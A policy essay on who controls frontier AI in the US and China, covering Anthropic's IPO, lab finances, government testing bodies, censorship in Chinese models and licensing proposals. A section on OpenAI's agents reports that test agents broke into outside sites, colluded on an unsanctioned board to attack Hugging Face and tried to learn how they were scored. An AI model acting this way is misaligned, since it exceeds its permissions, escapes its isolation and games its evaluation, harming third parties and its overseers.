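Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on the first day (Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026)).

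The new shareholders cannot vote the founders out, but they can sell their shares. A falling share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay researchers in stock, so selling can affect the managers even if nobody threatens them. Lindblom thought investors had the same kind of structural power over governments. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of the company's public purpose, but the first day's trading gave little sign of that.

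Listing also requires a company to publish quarterly results and warn investors about risks. Anthropic warns in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such a warning informs the public, but it also protects the company if shareholders later claim that it hid the danger. Shareholders can sue if a company misleads them about its safety practices and the share price then falls, so a listed lab has a reason to keep its promises but also to make them vague.

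### The price of a month's delay

Anthropic's updated filing of November 2 makes it possible to estimate what caution costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, or about $5.7 billion a month. Suppose that a new model would bring in 10 percent of sales. The filing does not give this share, so it is only an assumption. A month's delay would then cost:

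$5.7 billion × 0.10 = about $570 million

That almost exactly equals the company's $567 million operating loss for the whole quarter. If the new model brought in 30 percent of sales, the month would cost $1.7 billion.

The estimate could be too high, because some customers would keep paying for an older model while they waited. It could also be too low, because customers might move to a competitor and stay there, and the loss would then continue after the release. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage rather than subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and customers who pay by usage can switch quickly.

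Anthropic could easily survive such a delay. Sharma recommends that boards work out the cost of a 90-day pause before they approve a launch. If a pause cost Anthropic 10 percent of sales, it would lose about $1.7 billion, a little over 1 percent of the $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The company had also just given up about $600 million in a quarter through lower prices and discounts to keep customers, and its managers could accept a similar loss to allow more testing. The pressure against doing so comes mostly from investors, who expect growth. Growth had already slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

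### $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic has also promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this is due within a year, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, so at that rate the next year's commitments would exceed the company's revenue even before it paid its staff. If the other $825 billion were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $83 billion a year. It can draw on its cash for a while, but eventually its revenue must grow to cover these commitments.

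Some suppliers have tied their money to this growth. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, which are blacked out in the published contract. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent for its chips. The notes normally carry 9 percent annual interest, which is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.09 billion after a year. Google's contract matters more here than its non-voting shares because it rewards Anthropic for revenue and not for caution.

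OpenAI is under more pressure. In the quarter when Anthropic's revenue first passed OpenAI's, OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of nearly $7 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI's computing deals assume hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue a year. Woodward and Rogoyski think the need to finance training also explains why labs release so many models with only small improvements.

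Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to rivals without it. Amodei has asked for legal speed limits on the same technology. Both positions could be sincere, but shareholders who invested because of the plan would have a reason to oppose the limits.

### What the US government wants

The US government's official priority is American leadership in AI. Trump's January 2025 order on AI made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and his AI Action Plan that July was titled *Winning the Race*. The plan called for faster construction of data centers, fewer regulations and more exports of American AI. All three would also help the labs' shareholders.

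The military also wants speed. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a goal of putting new models into service within 30 days of their public release. A lab that delays a release for more testing therefore disappoints both its investors and the Pentagon.

Elected officials also worry about voters. Data centers were unpopular in early 2026, partly because people blamed them for higher electricity bills. In March, large technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power their data centers need. Their shareholders would presumably have preferred to split that cost with other electricity customers. The president can thus act against the companies to win elections, even when he favors them for the sake of growth. Layoffs caused by AI could create a similar conflict, since many businesses buy AI partly to reduce their wage bills.

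### What the Chinese party-state wants

*Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, reports that China's 2017 AI plan listed a stronger international position as the most important opportunity from AI, followed by national security and then social and economic development. Xi Jinping said in 2018 that AI could have a "lead goose effect", meaning that other countries would follow China's lead.

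In March 2024, Premier Li Qiang introduced the "AI Plus" campaign to spread AI through industry and society. The detailed policy of August 2025 covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It mainly promotes using AI, whereas American labs and their investors talk more about building the most capable model. Chinese cloud companies gain from wide use because they sell computing time, but the policy also rewards cheap models, which makes it harder for start-ups to earn a profit.

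The Party's proposals for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and other technologies. This goal of self-reliance sometimes conflicts with AI Plus, because companies that must use scarcer or weaker domestic chips have less computing power to offer customers. The dispute over Nvidia chips was therefore partly a conflict between two government aims.

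The party-state also wants to stay in power, and its AI rules reflect this fairly directly. According to *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026), providers of generative AI must "adhere to core socialist values" and prevent output that incites subversion, harms national unity or damages the country's image. Shareholders benefit from compliance only because it lets the company keep its permission to operate.

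### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a day apart in January 2026. Zhipu raised about $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million, and MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day. Investors were paying for future growth. Zhipu had lost about 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million yuan. MiniMax had lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025 on revenue of $53 million, though much of that loss was an accounting effect. Zhipu promised to spend about 70 percent of the money it raised on developing its models, and MiniMax promised to spend about 90 percent on research and development.

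Both companies warned that they might keep losing money and that American restrictions could limit their access to chips. MiniMax also faced a copyright lawsuit from Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery over its video generator. Chinese rules from 2023 forbid banks and law firms preparing an overseas listing from disparaging China's laws, policies or business environment in the listing documents. A company can warn in its prospectus that regulations may change, but it is much harder for it to state plainly that the Party might sacrifice shareholders to a political goal. Investors probably learn more about that risk from what happened to Ant Group and Didi than from the official warnings.

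A strict limit on foreign access to Chinese models would directly hurt MiniMax's shareholders, who depend on its sales abroad. Zhipu's investors have more to gain from AI Plus, because the company sells mostly within China.

### Political content in Chinese models

The party-state's aims measurably affect how Chinese models respond to political questions. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese and in English. DeepSeek refused to answer 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate.

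Deliberate training and filtering probably explain much of this gap. Censored training data could explain part of it, since the Chinese internet contains little criticism of the Party. But if the data were the main cause, one would expect a larger difference between languages, and Pan and Xu found that the language of the question mattered less than the model's country of origin.

Refusals are only the most visible effect of official guidance on Chinese models. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including models that other developers had built on Chinese ones, and found none completely free of this guidance. Some answered readily but repeated the government's position on subjects such as religion, culture or human rights. Removing the refusals did not remove this slant. Their study is qualitative, so it is better evidence that the slant exists than of how often users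 meet it. Wang describes a Ugandan chatbot based on Alibaba's Qwen that also softened criticism of Uganda's own government, which suggests the training can affect subjects the Chinese rules were not written for.

The labs seem to lose little business because of this control. Qwen models were the basis for 39 percent of new modified models on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to Colville and colleagues. Most developers want a cheap model that writes code or summarizes documents, and few ask it about Tiananmen Square. So shareholders have little reason to fight the Party's control over political content, though they probably would not have chosen it.

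### The order against "woke AI"

The US government has tried to influence political content too. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". In it, he criticized a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, as Google's Gemini had done in 2024. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Under guidance from December 2025, agencies must put these requirements into their contracts.

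Companies soon published evidence of their models' political neutrality. In October 2025 OpenAI tested its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics and reported that GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less political bias than earlier models. In November Anthropic released a test that used 1,350 pairs of requests written from opposing political viewpoints. Anthropic rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94 percent of cases, compared with 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4.

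The order probably encouraged companies to publish such tests, but it is hard to find a model change that the order clearly caused. Anthropic had trained Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, and Meta said in April 2025, before the order, that it was reducing a left-leaning bias in Llama. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid offending half of American voters. The order covers only what the government buys, so a lab can sell any model it likes to everyone else. In China, the rules apply to every chatbot open to the public.

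### Where interests coincide and clash

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of release | Owners and officials both usually want speed, but officials sometimes delay models that could help attackers | Both want wide use, but officials require political testing first |
| Safety spending | Owners pay to protect customers and reputation; the public also needs protection from harms the lab would not pay for | Similar, except that officials give political stability a high priority |
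| Chips | Nvidia's owners want sales to China, which security officials want to limit | Labs want the best chips, while officials want domestic ones |
| Foreign users | Labs want customers everywhere; officials may exclude some | Labs want foreign revenue; officials want influence abroad but fear leaks |
| Political content | Mostly the same interest in avoiding offense | The Party's interest, which labs accept as a cost |

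A profit-seeking owner and a government acting for the public should differ most over safety spending. Suppose an extra test costs $100 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, but the lab would pay for only $60 million of it through lawsuits and lost customers. The test would cost shareholders a net $40 million, although society would gain $900 million. A law that made the lab liable for more than a tenth of the harm would make the test worthwhile for shareholders too. Even full liability would be too weak an incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

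Some shareholders, such as pension funds, own a small part of nearly every listed company. They would lose money if an AI lab's mistake damaged banks, hospitals and airlines, so they might prefer more caution than the lab's own profits justify. But they have few votes at the leading American labs, where founders, a trust or a foundation control the board. Insulating managers from shareholders makes a lab more cautious only if the managers are more cautious than the shareholders.

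Governments do not always represent the public either. A government that wants a military lead, like shareholders, loses from delay and may accept risks that its citizens would reject. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models out of concern about cyberattacks. Officials did not ask Anthropic to train its next model more slowly. Slower training would have protected the public from less familiar dangers, but it would have threatened the lead over China that shareholders and the administration both wanted.

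## Who makes each decision about frontier AI

Different people control different decisions about a frontier model. A lab may be free to choose its training plan but need an official's consent to sell the resulting model. The table lists the decisions in the order they usually arise. Starting something means proposing it and supplying the money or staff, and blocking it means delaying or stopping it.

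| Decision | Country | Who starts it | Who can block it | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much compute to build | US | Cloud companies and labs | Local officials, voters, power companies | Data center ballot measures |
| | China | Companies, and the state for public computing hubs | Central officials; Washington, through chip controls | Nvidia's H200 |
| What to train | US | Labs | Nobody in advance | "Woke AI" order |
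| | China | Labs | The CAC, for political content in public services | DeepSeek and Huawei chips |
| What safety tests to run | US | Labs | Labs, which can turn outside testers away | White House accord |
| | China | The CAC for political tests, labs for most others | Labs, for tests the CAC does not require | Ernie Bot |
| Whether to release a model or its weights | US | Labs | Commerce Department and White House, for hosted models | Fable 5, GPT-5.6 |
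| | China | Labs | The CAC, for public services in China | Ernie Bot, DeepSeek R1 |
| Who may use it in war | US | The Pentagon | A lab, for its own model only | Anthropic's supply chain designation |
| | China | The People's Liberation Army (PLA) | No lab is known to have tried | PLA tenders for DeepSeek |
| Whether to sell it abroad | US | Companies | Commerce Department, foreign governments | Fable 5 |
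| | China | Companies | Central ministries | Manus |
| Whether to stop | US | Each lab | Courts, if labs stop by agreement | OpenAI's September pause |
| | China | Labs or the party-state | Nobody outside the Party | None known |

In both countries, companies start most decisions about frontier AI, and officials' role is mainly the power to block them. This supports the common claim that companies direct while governments block. The best counterexamples are decisions about compute.

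### Compute that governments plan

Chinese planners decide where much of the country's public computing capacity goes. In 2022 the state planning agency and several ministries approved eight national computing hubs, some in western regions with cheap electricity. According to Jernite and colleagues, central officials coordinate the sites and state-owned enterprises supply much of the investment. Since late 2025, new data centers with state funding have also had to use domestic AI chips. Officials have directing power when they choose a data center's site, supplier and purpose.

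China's push to build AI computing capacity has not worked very well. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese publications, that up to 80 percent of the new capacity stood idle, partly because builders had put it in remote places or designed it for work that few customers wanted. The push toward domestic chips also worked poorly at DeepSeek, which went back to training on Nvidia's chips.

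In the United States, the Energy Department does something comparable on a smaller scale. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia chips for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. That month, Anthropic was already using a cluster of nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own, less powerful chips. In November, Trump ordered the department to build a platform for training scientific models on government data.

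Governments therefore direct some AI work when they pay for the machines. Neither government is known to have used this power to produce a leading general-purpose model.

### The American testing center

Officials need to know what a lab's models can do before they can direct its work or even sensibly block it. In the US, finding this out is mainly the job of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISSI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It must also protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation, which can conflict with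 judging that technology's safety.

The center has good access to frontier models, even though it has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, and labs can leave their agreements with it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 and later renegotiated them. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

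The center also has very little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives its annual allocation as $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, also counts half of a two-year $10 million loan, for a total of about $15 million. At IFP's figure of about $350,000 a year for the full cost of one technical employee, that would pay for about 43 employees and leave nothing for computing. IFP estimates that the center needs $26 million for a limited version of its assigned tasks and $84 million for all of them. According to NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026), the administration has requested an increase from $11 million to $28 million for 2027. That would cover the limited version.

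In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

The center's findings have also become less public. After reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its test results, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it continue, in a letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026) in June. He argued partly that the center's public tests had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. NIST still lists the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese lab Z.ai released a week after those reports, so publication did not stop immediately or completely. By November, according to ABC News, the center had stopped publishing its research.

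White House officials have also taken more control of the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior staff would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics fear that politics or industry pressure could soften the center's findings. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring it money and attention. Both are plausible because the center cannot compel anyone and so depends on powerful people listening to it.

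### The NSA's classified threshold

The June 2 order lets a developer decline to hand over a model early, but not opt out of the NSA's "covered frontier model" label (Breaking Defense, 2026). The developer may also never learn how its model scored in the classified tests.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. The extra check would take time, but it seems worthwhile when an error could delay a product or let a dangerous one through.

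The program is legally voluntary, but Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst quoted in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), thinks companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a model as a security risk. Cairncross leads the work jointly with the treasury and commerce secretaries.

Access to models is uneven across the government. In late April, the NSA and the Commerce center could use Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but CISA, which helps protect power grids and hospitals from hackers, could not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The government considered the model a security concern but had to bargain with Anthropic to study it, and the White House was still negotiating wider access.

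The framework leaves out open-weight models. On the day officials told developers about this exemption, Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Testing before release matters most for open weights, because nobody can recall them afterward, though the exemption may do little harm while open models trail the best closed ones.

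### China's testing bodies

The CAC has compulsory powers, but its tests focus on chatbot output. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan identifies the CAC as the best counterpart for American officials who want to discuss mandatory testing, and the state planning agency as the best for AI policy in general. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

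Several other institutions do parts of that job. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, invites companies to register for safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT has also published security tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT believes that Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions.

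According to the Carnegie Endowment, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network founded in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published evaluations of frontier risks. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* reports that CAICT's Fangsheng benchmark apparently tests whether a model appeals for rights of its own.

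Chinese officials are doing more about AI safety. In July 2026 they began building a state-led safety benchmark, Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. In September they issued a third version of their AI safety framework, which covers agents but consists of principles, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

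Chinese labs publish little about their own safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The count treats minor variants and flagship models equally, and companies may have run tests privately. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that, as of 2025, none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them. It also describes compliance elsewhere as patchy.

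American officials are probably in a better position to find out whether a model could help attack a power grid, while Chinese officials have stronger legal authority to keep such a model off their market.

### Models in use inside the lab

Most official testing is tied to release. By the time the government gets its 30 days with a model under the June order, the lab may have used it internally for months, including to write code and run experiments for the next model. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies for the program, but no federal rule requires it. China's 2023 rules exempt research and internal use.

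California's SB 53 comes closest to covering this period. It requires the largest developers to assess whether their internal use of models could cause a catastrophe and to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline takes effect in January 2027.

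Under these rules, the state receives a document written by the lab but has no right to test the model. California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers catastrophes, deaths and injuries from a loss of control or misuse of stolen weights, and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. It may not cover an agent that breaks into a website without injuring anyone.

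The gap matters more as AI does more to build AI. If an internal model designs much of its successor, a regulator who first sees the successor a month before launch can delay its sale but cannot undo what either model has already done inside the lab.

### The break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' break-in in Australia and missed their visits to two US government websites. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned managers months before the July attack on Hugging Face that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. Managers reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

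OpenAI also largely decided whom to tell and when, and it let weeks pass before it told Australia.

The evaluator METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. METR's account is far more detailed than anything a government has published about the attack, but it presumably depended on records from OpenAI. The National Transportation Safety Board has a standing duty to investigate plane crashes, but no American agency has one for AI accidents.

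Only OpenAI could have stopped the agents while they were running. The June order told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the main federal hacking law requires intentional access, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. California sued four months later, and the Federal Trade Commission sent its subpoenas in the autumn. An advocacy group also sued under California's anti-hacking law. These actions may make labs more careful, but OpenAI admitted another intrusion on September 20, weeks after announcing new safeguards.

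Like OpenAI's systems, systems from Anthropic and Meta hacked outside organizations during tests, according to *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026). Taylor wants the US government to build public, standardized testing tools. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to launch by early 2027 would define how companies report incidents. That could produce better reports than the Australian government got, but the labs would be writing the rules for their own disclosures.

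No comparable break-in by a Chinese lab's agents is widely known. Since November 2025, Chinese operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, so a hacked company might well alert officials before the lab did, but the public might never hear of the break-in.

### How the two militaries get models

The Pentagon buys frontier models from companies, and in July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Under the national security directive of June 2026, defense and intelligence agencies are to give their staff the most advanced models without delay and use a variety of suppliers, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). A company's refusal achieves less when an agency has more suppliers. For example, when Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon continued the program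 with other contractors.

The Anthropic dispute shows the same limit. The company could keep Claude out of uses it objected to, but it could not stop the Pentagon from signing with OpenAI. The Pentagon also struggled to do without Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, used Anthropic's Mythos model despite the blacklist. By August the NSA was experimenting with the model to test the defenses of American military networks and assessing how well it found weaknesses in Chinese and Russian ones.

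Who controls a model in military use depends partly on where it runs. Anthropic cannot switch off a copy installed on the Pentagon's own systems. But parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the June export-control dispute, so the Commerce Department's order to a company disrupted American intelligence work.

The PLA also buys from private companies. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 Chinese military contract awards related to AI from 2023 and 2024. About three-quarters of the 338 organizations that won at least two were companies and other suppliers with no declared state ownership. Reuters reported in October 2025 finding a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A tender shows what the military wanted, but not whether DeepSeek knew about it or helped.

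No Chinese AI lab is publicly known to have refused the PLA. The closest case is the robot maker Unitree, which joined Boston Dynamics and other companies in a 2022 pledge not to weaponize their general-purpose robots. In 2024 Chinese troops displayed rifle-carrying robot dogs that appeared to be Unitree's, and the company said it had not sold them to the military. A lab that refused privately would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of public refusals is weak evidence that none happened.

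In either country, a lab that publishes its models' weights gives up most of its control over who uses them in war, so refusing military use might not achieve much. DeepSeek's license lets anyone use its open models for any purpose. Chinese military researchers had earlier adapted Meta's Llama, although its license prohibited military use.

### Licensing training runs

Officials in both countries mostly act after a lab has chosen what to build. To change that, they would have to intervene before or during training, and no American official now has clear legal authority to stop a commercial training run. The most detailed plan comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which proposes four kinds of rules that would become stricter as models grow more dangerous:

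1. A developer notifies the government before a very large training run, later submits a risk assessment, and eventually needs approval.
2. It protects the model's weights to a set security standard, with help from intelligence agencies at the highest level.
3. Large data centers report how customers use their chips, and auditors or inspectors look for secret training runs.
4. Independent testers examine the finished model, and a regulator can refuse its release.

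A company that broke the rules would lose the right to amass advanced chips in large numbers. The first rule would shift the most power from labs to the regulator, because a regulator that can reject a lab's plan until the lab changes it has begun to direct the research.

The rules need a threshold, and Belfield uses 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Suppose that a cluster has 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. It reaches the threshold in:

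10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

A limit that only a few unusual projects could reach in 2024 would now apply to much of the ordinary work at the largest labs, so officials would have to keep raising it. But raising it could let through a dangerous model that a lab had trained more efficiently. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less effective if frontier training no longer needed huge, visible clusters.

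A regulator would also need enough experts to judge training plans, and a center that can afford about 43 experts could not review every large training run in the country. Without enough experts, the regulator would probably either approve whatever the labs submitted or delay everything.

Agreeing on rules is also politically difficult. Lennett recalls some Trump administration officials speaking of an "FDA for AI" in the spring,.but the June order specifically denied any authority for licensing. Anthropic wants mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous releases. OpenAI wants one federal standard in place of state laws, and Google prefers an industry-backed body under federal supervision. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early limits on open models. Of these proposals, Amodei's speed limits would constrain work inside the lab the most.

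China could introduce licensing more easily, since no independent court or legislature would stand in the way. Its draft export controls already single out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If officials required a license to train models above that threshold, the CAC or another ministry would gain a power over research that no Chinese regulator is known to have used. Licensing would also slow down companies that officials are counting on to catch up with the United States.

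### Public ownership of compute

Belfield's most ambitious proposal is for the United States and its allies to train frontier models in a joint project with companies, at heavily guarded sites. This would change control more than licensing would, because whoever allocates computing time decides which models are trained. Belfield argues that a joint project could be more legitimate and secure, and less prone to misuse, than a project run by a technology company or a single country.

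A government that owns chips but rents them out, as Chinese public hubs do, leaves the choice of research to its customers. To direct the research itself, it would have to decide who gets the chips and bring in people who can design a training run, most of whom now work for the labs. It could hire them or contract with their employers, but a contractor that understood the technology better than the government would keep much of its influence.

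A successful public project would also remove a check on military use of AI. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it owned the model and had other customers. If the government owned the leading model, no company could withhold it from the military, and limits on that use would depend on Congress, the courts, allied governments and the project's own staff.
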